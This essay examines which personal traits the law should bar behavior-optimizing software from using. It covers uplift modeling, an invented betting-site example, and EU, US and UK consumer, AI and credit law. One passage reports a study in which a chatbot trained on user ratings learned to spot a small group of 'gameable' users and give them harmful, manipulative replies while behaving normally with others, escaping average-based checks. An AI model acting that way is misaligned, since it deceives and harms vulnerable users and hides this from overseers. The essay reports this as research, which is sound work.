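# Which User Traits Should Be Forbidden Inputs for Systems That Optimize Human Behavior

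## What does it mean to forbid an input?

A forbidden input is a fact about a person that a rule bars a system from using, directly or through substitutes. In many countries, for example, a bank may not consider an applicant's race or sex when deciding on a loan. Companies now use software to decide which advertisement a person sees, what discount arrives by email, which video plays next and how a chatbot words its reply. They tune that software to raise something they can measure, such as purchases, clicks or time spent. A child, a person in debt or a gambler who cannot stop may respond more strongly to these choices than other people, so a system that has this information, or can infer it, will tend to use it.

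Deciding which facts the law should forbid systems to use is partly a moral question. It is also a technical one, because a system can "use" a fact in several ways, and a rule that prevents one may still allow the others.

### How a behavior-optimizing system chooses

A behavior-optimizing system is software that picks an action for each person to raise a measured response. Let x stand for the features the system holds about someone (age, past purchases, the time of day), a for an action it could take, and Y(a) for the person's response to that action. If action a costs the operator c(a), the system will

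choose the a that maximizes E[Y(a) | X = x] − c(a)

where E[ ... | X = x] means the average over people whose features are x. Nothing in the formula refers to why people respond.

When the choice is between acting and doing nothing, what counts is uplift: the change that the system's action causes in a person's response, compared with no action. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, write the average uplift among people with features x as

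τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y(1) is what a person does after getting the message or offer, and Y(0) is what the same person would have done without it. Nobody can observe both, so the operator usually runs an experiment, sending the offer to a random subset of its customers and comparing similar people who did and did not get it. A firm that routinely tests offers this way therefore already has the data to estimate who is easiest to influence.

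Uplift is easy to confuse with an ordinary forecast of behavior. Athey and her coauthors studied over 53,000 community college students in New York, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The best students to target first were those with a middling likelihood of filing. Targeting those least likely to file, as an administrator with a limited budget might, did very poorly. Athey and her coauthors estimated that reminding a well-chosen half of the students would have yielded about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

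*Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the four types of customer that marketers distinguish. "Sure things" buy with or without the offer, "lost causes" don't buy either way, "persuadables" buy only if they get the offer, and "do-not-disturbs" respond worse when the company contacts them. The company should spend its money on the persuadables. *Uplift Modeling for Multiple Treatments with Cost Optimization* (2019) points out that cost matters too, since a promotional email is almost free to send but the company pays when the customer redeems the offer. *LCM-Promo* (2026) describes a system in commercial use that allocates promotions to lapsed customers of the delivery platform iFood. In a live test, it raised conversions by 1% and cut promotion costs by 6% against the comparison method, and iFood then extended it to all lapsed customers.

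### A betting site with 1,000 users

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A betting site has 1,000 users and can send any of them a bonus that costs it 5 pounds. The bonus raises spending by 40 pounds for each of the 100 users in gambling distress and by 2 pounds for each of the other 900. For simplicity, all extra spending counts as income to the site.

| Who gets the bonus | Extra spending | Cost of bonuses | Gain to the site |
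|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| All 1,000 users | £5,800 | £5,000 | £800 |
| The 900 not in distress | £1,800 | £4,500 | −£2,700 |
| The 100 in distress | £4,000 | £500 | £3,500 |

An optimizer with distress among its features sends the bonus to the 100 and to no one else, because 40 is more than 5 and 2 is less. The site earns 3,500 pounds. Its engineers asked for profit, and nobody told the software to look for people with a gambling problem. (Whether the result changes once the site deletes the distress column depends on what its other data reveal, which a later section works out.)

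### Predicting risk and predicting susceptibility

Credit and insurance models mainly predict the chance that a borrower will default or a driver will crash. Lenders and insurers want to avoid these events, so they refuse applicants the model marks as fragile or offer them a worse price. The standard complaint is that such models shut people out. The 100 gamblers have the opposite complaint, that the site has picked them for extra attention because they are fragile.

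Accuracy also has different effects in the two cases. With a more accurate credit model, a lender turns away fewer people who would have repaid, so at least some applicants benefit. With a more accurate model of susceptibility, the betting site finds more of the people in distress and wastes fewer bonuses on everyone else. The two kinds of system can be hard to separate in practice, because a lender that predicts risk when it estimates default is also optimizing behavior when it chooses whom to tempt with a loan offer.

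Predicting susceptibility is not necessarily wrong in itself. The New York students were susceptible to reminders, and the reminders helped them claim money for college. Whether such a prediction is acceptable depends on why people respond and whom the response harms. The law professor Oren Bar-Gill makes this distinction for prices in Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024). Bar-Gill says that charging one buyer more because that buyer is richer or likes the product more can be reasonable, but that the harm is "significantly larger" when the higher price reflects only a stronger cognitive bias. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Bar-Gill and Sunstein extend the point to markets generally, arguing that algorithms are likely to help consumers who are well informed and free of such biases, and can seriously harm those who are not.

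An economic model has similarly mixed results. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that learns which products have "glossiness", the paper's term for attributes that make a product look better than it is. Users benefit from the platform's AI if the gloss wears off quickly. If it lasts, the platform can profit from steering users to glossy products, which leaves users worse off.

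The measured response doesn't distinguish a contented bettor from a desperate one, because forty pounds from either is the same number in the data. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) makes this argument about social media feeds, which optimize clicks and viewing time as stand-ins for what people want. Quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, so the feeds learn to provoke them. Lerman calls the resulting mismatch "functional, not intended".

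### Exploitation without intent

*Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) describes how a feed that maximizes engagement could harm people who are ill. Depressed users may engage more with sad and hopeless content. The feed treats this like any other interest, such as taco recipes, and shows them more of it. Extra taco recipes are harmless, but extra hopeless content may deepen a user's depression while increasing engagement, the feed's measure of success.

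That scenario is plausible rather than measured, but an experiment with chatbots has produced something close to it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes training a chatbot to earn good ratings from simulated users, including some in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they would approve of replies they should have rejected, the chatbot learned to recognize them from cues in their earlier messages. It gave them harmful replies and behaved normally with the rest. The users were artificial and the model was small, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial products. The experiment does show that a system can learn to target even a very small vulnerable group, and that a check of its average behavior could easily miss this.

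Evidence from companies is patchier. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal Meta documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them because the company's system matches advertisements to interests. The article appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. A Meta spokesman replied that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's work against fraud.

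The closest real counterpart to the invented betting site is Sky Betting and Gaming, which a recovering gambling addict sued in the High Court in London. According to Computer Weekly's report *High Court*, the trial judge found that the company's marketing team used "propensity modelling" and fed customers' responses back into its campaigns. Company witnesses accepted that some of the "high-value" customers the company most wanted to market to might also be those most at risk of harm. The company's models marked the claimant as high-value but never as risky enough to stop the marketing, because he didn't have enough money to reach the spending levels that would have triggered a stop. In a separate matter, the UK's data protection regulator had found no evidence that the company deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

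The claimant won at trial, but in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside and held that the case must go back to the High Court. It decided that the test for consent to data processing is objective, so a customer's vulnerability does not affect whether they consented. The claimant's argument that the company processed his data unfairly remains undecided. The facts about the modelling are still useful as a description of how such a business can work, but not as proof of a breach.

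### Protected attributes, vulnerabilities and proxies

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. Lawyers, especially in the United States, distinguish two ways of breaking that law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute or an intentional stand-in for it. An employer who rejects women commits it, and so does one who rejects everyone who has bought maternity clothes in order to exclude women. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of an employer who selects applicants from famous, expensive universities. If some racial groups rarely attend them, the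 rule keeps those groups out without mentioning race. Whether the rule is lawful then depends largely on how well the employer can justify it.

Neither idea fits the betting site very well. Most discrimination statutes apply only to a list of protected characteristics, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, and gambling distress is not usually on the list. It is better described as a vulnerability, meaning a trait, state or situation that makes a person less able than others to resist or judge an attempt at influence. Strümke and colleagues stress that vulnerability can be permanent or momentary and that it depends on the setting. For example, poor impulse control matters for in-game purchases, and the raised appetite for risk that can come with bipolar disorder matters for online gambling. Some traits, such as disability, are both protected characteristics and vulnerabilities, but no list of protected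 characteristics would include a bad week after a bereavement, which is also a vulnerability. Legal definitions vary, and the next section covers them.

A proxy is a permitted feature, or a combination of permitted features, that carries information about a forbidden trait, so learning it changes the best guess about the trait. One in ten of the betting site's users is in distress. If six in ten of those who often deposit money at three in the morning are in distress, the hour of deposit is a proxy for distress. The proxy is imperfect because four in ten of these night-time depositors are not in distress, and some people in distress deposit at noon.

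### Five things a rule can forbid

A legislature that wants to protect the 100 gamblers could forbid the site from collecting the trait, feeding it to the model, inferring it, using proxies for it, or producing unequal or harmful effects. A company can obey one of these bans and still do what another would prohibit.

A ban on collection would stop the site from asking new users whether they have had treatment for addiction, or from buying that information elsewhere. The ban works only as far as it covers the sources the site uses. Lord Justice Warby's judgment in the Sky Betting case, *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), records evidence that the company built its user profiles mainly from customers' transactions, so a ban on tracking cookies alone would have left most of that material in place. Collection bans can also prevent operators from protecting customers. The Gambling Commission's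 *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) tells British online operators to stop direct marketing and new bonus offers to customers who show strong indicators of harm, and an operator cannot follow that instruction if it is forbidden to look for those indicators.

A ban on feeding the trait to a model is narrower. The site's safety team may keep a list of customers in distress, but the model that picks bonus recipients never receives it. The British guidance suggests a variation, since under it the marketing operation needs the list to exclude those customers. A rule could let the site use distress to withhold a bonus but not to send one.

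Inferred traits need separate treatment because the system estimates them from other data, without the person stating them. Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that the American retailer Target reportedly built a pregnancy score from purchases of about 25 products and used it to advertise to women at a time when shopping habits are more likely to change. A rule against estimating pregnancy would have prohibited this score, but a rule against asking customers whether they were pregnant would not.

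A proxy can affect decisions even when no one estimates the trait. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a bank whose training data contain nothing about skin colour. The system links one postcode to frequent defaults, and the bank rejects applicants who live there. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the refusals fall on one racial group, even though the bank has no record or estimate of anyone's race. A ban on proxies covers this case, but it must specify how strongly a proxy has to correlate with the trait, since the postcode may also help predict repayment.

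A ban on effects restricts how outcomes may differ between groups, whatever inputs the system uses. The tutoring company Princeton Review charged between 6,600 and 8,400 dollars for an online service, depending on where in the United States customers lived. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites an investigation which found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to be charged the higher prices, regardless of income. The company probably didn't intend this and may simply have tested what customers in each area would pay. For the betting site, such a rule might prohibit giving users in distress more bonuses than other users. Checking compliance would require knowing which users are in distress.

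## When does consumer law treat a person as vulnerable?

To decide whether a sales practice is unfair, a court or regulator usually works out how a typical customer would react to it. It departs from that standard only when the practice targets or affects people who are easier to mislead or pressure. The betting site's 100 users in distress therefore get extra protection only if they fit this legal category, which the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom define differently.

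### The average consumer and the vulnerable group

The main European law on unfair selling is the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Under Article 5, a practice is unfair if it both breaches "professional diligence" (roughly, the skill and honesty that customers can expect of a trader) and materially distorts the economic behavior of the average consumer, or is likely to. EU law describes this consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect".

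*Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a blog post on the case law, explains that the average consumer standard is objective but "not statistical", and that judges use their own judgment to decide how a typical person would react, taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. For the betting site's bonus, a court would consider whether it distorted the choices of a reasonably careful bettor. The average rise in spending of 5.80 pounds per user would be of little use in deciding this. Under this test, the bonus probably did not distort the choices of the 900 users who spend 2 pounds more.

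The directive has two exceptions. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, such as children, the court considers how the average member of that group would react. Article 5(3) deals with practices that reach everyone but distort the behavior only of vulnerable people. It applies when

- the people affected form "a clearly identifiable group";
- they are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity"; and
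- the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this.

The court then judges the practice from the viewpoint of the average member of the vulnerable group. With a betting site, the court considers how a bettor in distress would react, rather than a careful bettor. This doesn't by itself make the practice unlawful, because someone still has to show that the site breached professional diligence.

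Some of the 100 gamblers would fit Article 5(3) better than others. Addiction plausibly counts as a mental infirmity, but debt doesn't fall under any of the article's grounds of infirmity, age or credulity. Foreseeability should be easy to show even if no manager looked at who was getting the bonuses, because any betting company can expect some of its customers to be addicted. The requirement of a "clearly identifiable group" could be harder to meet. If the model ranks users on a continuous scale of expected response, the site could argue that its software never identified a group.

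Courts seldom reach these questions. According to *Not all consumers are the same*, an article on how EU law distinguishes between consumers, it is safe to assume that neither exception applies, because generally neither does. Most cases therefore depend on how much weakness a court attributes to the average consumer.

### Cognitive bias and the Compass Banca case

The Court of Justice of the EU considered this question in November 2024 in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22). *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) sets out the facts. When customers signed for a personal loan, an Italian bank also gave them an optional insurance policy to sign, covering risks unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority found that customers widely believed the two came as a package. It called this "framing" and asked the bank to leave seven days between the signatures. The bank offered other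 commitments, but the authority considered them insufficient and fined the bank 4.7 million euros.

On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the law should still treat the average consumer as perfectly rational, given what psychologists now know about cognitive biases (systematic errors in people's decisions). The Court answered that the law had never treated the average consumer as perfectly rational. A "reasonably" observant person can have biases, and national courts may take this into account. The Court had already accepted in earlier cases that people pay more attention to some goods than to others, and that pictures on a package can mislead them even when the ingredient list is correct.

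But the Court also held that the risk that a bias will occur is not enough to make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would materially distort the behavior of a reasonably careful person. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently. In the bank's case, the Court held that framing involves no pressure in itself and so is not aggressive in all circumstances, though it may still be misleading. *Who is the average consumer?* notes that the Court, in that part of the judgment, listed the fact that a loan applicant "is normally in need" among the circumstances to consider. Financial need can therefore matter in a case even when no one has classified borrowers as a vulnerable group.

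The ruling is most useful against a practice that exploits a bias almost everyone shares. It is less useful against a system that learns each user's particular weakness, because an offer that works on one person may not sway the average consumer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly notes that the average consumer's perspective may not help when an AI system sends highly personalized messages designed to manipulate individuals.

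### The wording proposed in November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive. Because it is a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, and despite its title it would also cover offline sales. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

The Commission's proposal changes the causes of vulnerability in Article 5(3). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal replaces "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability", keeps age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The added phrase comes from the directive's existing rules on aggressive selling, where knowingly exploiting a customer's misfortune already counts against a trader.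 Under the proposal, the phrase would also help determine whose viewpoint a court adopts in the general fairness test.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the change because it recognizes that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from categories like age or disability. They say it consolidates how lawyers had come to read the directive. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive had already treated infirmity, age and credulity as examples rather than a closed list. Unlike that guidance, a regulation would bind courts.

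A user who has just lost a parent or a job could benefit from the new wording. The misfortune would have to be grave enough to impair judgment, which excludes an ordinary bad week. The Commission also says that it is carrying over the substance of the directive's general clause, so the user would probably still have to belong to a group whose vulnerability the trader could foresee. That requirement suits a toy advertiser better than a betting site, which can foresee that some customers will be bereaved but can only tell which ones by looking for signs of it. (Articles 12 and 13 of the proposal restrict profiled advertising and pricing directly, and the section on advertising, pricing and feeds covers them.)

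### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act comes closer than the directive to forbidding an input. The directive uses vulnerability to choose a viewpoint, while Article 5(1)(b), which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four conditions that must all be met for the prohibition to apply, with a plausible causal link between them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

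**Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.** A betting site uses one when it runs a learned model to choose who gets a bonus.

**The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.** The Commission interprets "vulnerability" broadly to include cognitive, emotional and physical susceptibility, but only when it results from belonging to one of these groups. Age covers everyone under 18, and older people whose cognitive capacities have declined or who struggle with complex technology. One of the guidelines' examples is an AI toy that gives children digital rewards for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. A hypothetical example is a therapy chatbot that steers people with mental disabilities towards expensive medical products.

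The social or economic category is the widest. It includes people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, and can include people in temporary situations such as unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status. The Commission's main example is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. The postcode serves as a proxy for people who might respond out of despair.

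The guidelines contrast this with systems that target people by the model of their phone, the size of their city or how much they travel. These features may reflect income in general, but the Commission says they don't determine whether someone is in the kind of situation the Act covers, so Article 5(1)(b) does not apply. That is reasonable for each feature alone, but optimizers usually combine features, and a model that used dozens of them might identify over-indebted people more accurately than a postcode does. The Commission excludes these features because they are only loosely connected to vulnerable groups, so the exclusion should arguably not apply when a combination of them is closely connected to one.

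Accidental bias is not automatically exploitation either, because an operator whose system treats disadvantaged people worse due to poor training data has not specifically targeted them. The Commission makes an exception for operators who know that their system unlawfully discriminates against such people, know that significant harm is likely and fail to correct it. This exception could matter a great deal for behavior-optimizing systems, because operators often learn which people their system treats differently only after it has been running.

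**The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behavior.** The impact must be substantial, but no one needs to have intended it, so engineers who optimized their software only for profit could meet this condition. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques, Article 5(1)(a), also requires that the technique appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) does not, because the Commission presumes that the protected groups are already less able to defend themselves.

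**The distorted behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.** The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on someone other than the user. The Commission weighs how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it accumulates. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold. Higher insurance prices that exploit the situation of people on low incomes can exceed it. The betting site's bonus could too. Forty pounds is a modest sum, but a gambler who gets the bonus every week spends an extra 2,080 pounds a year. The Commission also considers whether the operator could have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it.

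The ban leaves out many vulnerabilities. It excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone may experience them, and by that reasoning it probably excludes bereavement too. An operator who exploits a lonely person may still violate Article 5(1)(a), but only by using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Addiction has no category of its own, so the ban protects gamblers only if their addiction disables them or they are poor or in debt. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that both bans have a high threshold and some highly subjective elements. The vulnerability ban is narrow because the Commission wants to leave room for learning games, assistive robots and similar products that help children, older people or people with disabilities by adapting to them.

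### American and British tests

American federal law has no general definition of a vulnerable consumer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, set out its approach to deception in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that matters to their decision. If a practice affects or is directed primarily to a particular group, the FTC judges reasonableness from that group's perspective. The statement gives the example of a company that markets a cure to the terminally ill, who may be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

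This standard needs no list of traits, because any group can qualify. An illness counts if it affects how people understand the claim. The standard's weakness is that it applies only when something is misleading. If the betting site's bonus is exactly as described in the email, the deception rule doesn't help the 100 gamblers.

The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid themselves and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The statute doesn't mention vulnerability, but vulnerability can affect what a person can reasonably avoid. In a 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC gave the example of sellers who exert undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers" by promoting fraudulent cures to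 seriously ill cancer patients.

Suppose the FTC applied this test to the betting site. Losing money is the most common kind of substantial injury. The site would reply that customers can avoid the loss by ignoring the email, so the case would depend on whether an addicted person can do that. The site could not defend the emails by citing the benefits of bonuses for ordinary customers, because the optimizer sends those customers no bonuses.

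Britain kept the EU's average-consumer test after leaving the Union. Lewis Silkin's *European Court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that equivalent provisions in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had implemented the directive. The Act's list of possible causes of vulnerability includes age, physical or mental health, credulity and the circumstances people are in. Britain added circumstances to its general consumer law before the EU proposed doing so and, unlike the EU's proposal, does not require them to be grave enough to impair judgment.

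The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has a more detailed scheme. In its 2021 guidance, a vulnerable customer is someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. The FCA names four drivers:

- health, which includes disability, long-term illness and addiction;
- life events, such as bereavement, job loss or the end of a relationship;
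- resilience, meaning the ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks, which debt and low savings reduce;
- capability, which covers poor literacy, weak digital skills and little confidence with money.

All 100 gamblers would probably show at least one of these drivers, and so would much of the population. The FCA estimated that 53% of British adults had a characteristic of vulnerability in October 2020, during the pandemic. The FCA can define vulnerability this broadly because it tells firms to understand and respond to customers' needs, for example by offering a borrower more time to pay. A ban on using the same characteristics for any purpose would stop such help.

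### A group, a passing state or a relationship?

These definitions differ on what vulnerability is. The directive's original wording describes it mainly as a feature of certain groups, while the FCA's reference to life events and the EU's new phrase "misfortune or circumstance" describe it as a condition that people enter and leave.

The difference affects how many people a rule must cover. Suppose 100 of the betting site's 1,000 users are in distress at any given time, and that a spell lasts three months on average. There would then be about 400 spells a year, involving up to 400 users. A list of vulnerable users made in January would, by December, miss many of those in distress and wrongly include others who had recovered. The optimizer doesn't have this problem, because it updates its estimates whenever new data arrive. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that traders can now detect when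 consumers are grieving or under financial stress and tailor their practices accordingly.

Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2021) go further and define digital vulnerability as "a universal state of defencelessness and susceptibility" to the power imbalances of digital commerce. They call it architectural, because it depends on how a company designs its marketplace; relational, because it arises between a particular seller and a particular consumer; and data-driven, because the seller's data about the consumer help to produce it. Even a well-educated, solvent adult can be vulnerable in this sense. For example, a user's habit of betting heavily only after a favourite football team loses is harmless until a betting site discovers it and times its bonuses to match.

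This account describes behavior-optimizing systems better than the group model does. In *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021) similarly warn that personalized marketing can create new vulnerabilities as well as exploit existing ones. But universal vulnerability is hard to use as a legal test, because it doesn't identify the people who need protection most, and a regulator still has to decide which personalized offers are acceptable. Hinrichs and De Hert point out that the Court of Justice did not adopt the universal view in *Compass Banca*.

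One way to apply the theory is to regulate the company's conduct without defining the consumer's traits. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, recommended a clause stating explicitly that exploiting digital asymmetry or digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence. Under such a clause, the football fan would not need to prove that they belong to any group.

Others object to basing rules on vulnerability at all. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a data-policy think tank with corporate members, argued that protections for categories such as age or health status would overlap with existing EU rules on sensitive data and create legal uncertainty. It also warned that companies would have to work out who is vulnerable, "in which context, and at what moment in time", which could lead to more invasive profiling. This warning is a stronger objection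 to a duty to identify and protect vulnerable customers than to a ban on exploiting them, at least for companies whose software already estimates who is most responsive. The proposed Digital Fairness Act partly addresses the concern, because Articles 12 and 13 state that traders need not process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable.

### Which definitions could become a list of traits?

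Age is the easiest trait to list, because a company can store, check or delete a date of birth. Disability is harder, because it covers many conditions whose effects vary with the product. Credulity is harder still, because companies have no direct record of it. The closest thing they could measure is how strongly someone has responded to previous offers. That is very close to uplift, so a rule against using credulity could amount to a rule against estimating who is easy to persuade.

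A law can list temporary states by naming particular events, as the FCA does with bereavement and job loss, but it would also have to define when each state starts and ends. An open phrase such as "specific misfortune or circumstance" avoids that problem by leaving the decision to a court. That works in a lawsuit but gives an engineer little help in choosing which data to remove.

The table applies the definitions to five imagined customers. The entries for the EU laws are likely readings, since courts have decided few of these points. They cover only whether the person's vulnerability counts under each law. The other conditions, such as distortion and harm, would still have to be met.

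| Customer | Directive, Article 5(3) | Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 5(3) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | FCA's four drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 85, with declining memory | Yes: age or infirmity | Yes: age or disability | Yes: age | Yes: health or capability |
| Addicted to gambling | Probably: infirmity | Probably: disability or circumstance | Only if the addiction amounts to a disability | Yes: health |
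| Over-indebted | Only if the three causes are examples | If grave enough to impair judgment | Yes: economic situation | Yes: resilience |
| Recently bereaved | Only if the three causes are examples | If grave enough to impair judgment | Probably not | Yes: life events |
| Bets heavily after a team's defeat | Probably not | Probably not | No | No |

The football fan in the last row fits none of the four definitions, and adding "bets after defeats" to a list would protect only people with that habit. To cover the fan, a rule would have to forbid the site from choosing customers because its model predicts they are unusually easy to influence. That rule would also forbid helpful targeting, such as the New York financial-aid reminders, unless it included a condition about harm.

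## Which traits do credit and insurance law forbid?

Lenders and insurers must follow more specific rules than most sellers. Credit and insurance laws name particular traits and specify what a company may do with each, so a court doesn't first have to decide whether the customer was vulnerable. Some of these lists of traits are about fifty years old, and they offer useful evidence of how forbidding an input works in practice. But legislators wrote them mostly to stop companies from excluding or overcharging people, not to protect people who are easy to tempt.

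### The American list for credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) makes it unlawful for a US lender to discriminate against an applicant, in any aspect of a credit transaction, because of:

- race, color, religion or national origin;
- sex or marital status;
- age, provided the applicant is legally able to sign a contract;
- income from a public assistance program; or
- the applicant's good-faith use of rights under federal consumer credit law, such as challenging improper debt collection.

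The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules that implement the Act, called Regulation B. According to its latest revision of those rules, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Act covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974, and Congress added the other grounds in 1976.

The list does not include debt, illness or addiction. A lender needs to know an applicant's debts to judge whether the applicant can repay, so forbidding that input would make little sense for loans, even if it makes sense for the betting site's bonuses.

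Regulation B generally lets a lender consider any information it obtains, as long as it doesn't use the information to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The CFPB's *Rules concerning evaluation of applications* adds narrower bans, some of which cover inferences and proxies. A lender may not use statistics about how likely a category of people is to have children, or assume that their income will fall as a result, so it can't estimate a future pregnancy even if it never asks about one. If a lender counts income from part-time work, alimony or a pension, it must judge that income's reliability by the applicant's own circumstances, not group averages.

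One rule lets a lender consider whether there is a telephone in the applicant's home, but not whether it is listed in the applicant's name. The likely reason is that a married couple's telephone was often listed in the husband's name, so a missing listing was better evidence of an applicant's sex than of her finances. A ban on one named proxy is easy to obey and to check, but it does not address other proxies.

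The law still allows lenders to use other facts that correlate with forbidden traits. For example, national origin is a prohibited basis, but a lender may consider immigration status, which can affect its ability to collect the debt.

### Age as a partly forbidden input

Age is one of the forbidden traits, but a lender may still use it in a credit-scoring model if the model is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound" and does not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. If the model awards points by age, applicants 62 or over must get at least as many as the younger age group that gets the most.

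Suppose that a lender's repayment data supported the following points:

| Age of applicant | Points the data support | Points the lender may award |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 10 | 10 |
| 30–44 | 18 | 18 |
| 45–61 | 25 | 25 |
| 62 and over | 20 | 25 or more |

The lender has to ignore the drop after 61, but it can still deduct points from a 22-year-old because of age. It may also use one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else. Because the second card covers such a wide range of ages, the CFPB doesn't regard it as scoring age.

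The rules are stricter when a loan officer judges each application. The officer may not reject someone for being 60, but may use age to answer a specific question about repayment. For example, an elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5 percent down if the loan term is longer than their life expectancy and selling the home might not cover the debt. The same applicant might qualify with a larger down payment or a shorter loan.

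Under these rules, a lender may favor someone for being 70 but may not penalize them for it. This is the one-way design suggested earlier for the betting site's use of distress.

### What changed in July 2026

Until this year, Regulation B recognized disparate impact, which credit lawyers call the "effects test". A lender could defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet that need equally well.

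The CFPB removed this test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for an effects test. The rule did not change the list of prohibited traits or the ban on disparate treatment. That ban still covers neutral criteria that serve as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait.

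A lender might reject many applicants from one ZIP code. If a manager chose the ZIP code to keep out Black applicants, the lender has broken the law. If a model weighted the ZIP code heavily because it helped predict default, then on the CFPB's reading ECOA does not forbid this, even if most of the people rejected are Black and another model would have predicted default equally well. A lender whose staff notice the pattern and keep the model anyway falls between these cases. The CFPB declined requests to specify what evidence would prove discrimination and left that question to the courts.

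The CFPB bases its reading mainly on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing statutes that refer to the consequences of an action, with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA only forbids lenders to "discriminate" on a prohibited basis. Earlier regulators relied on congressional committee reports, which the CFPB considers too weak a basis. It also worries that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race and sex when they design their policies, and burdens developers of AI models that could expand access to credit.

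Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, replies that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind. A 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* and said courts were free to "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had accepted such claims, and two others had assumed, without deciding, that they were possible.

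The argument from the text is serious, but the remaining rule on proxies offers little protection against models that learn their own proxies. A credit model has no intentions, and its engineers may not know which combination of features carries information about race. When commenters raised this problem for AI-driven lending, the CFPB answered that disparate-treatment claims remain available and that any gap is Congress's choice.

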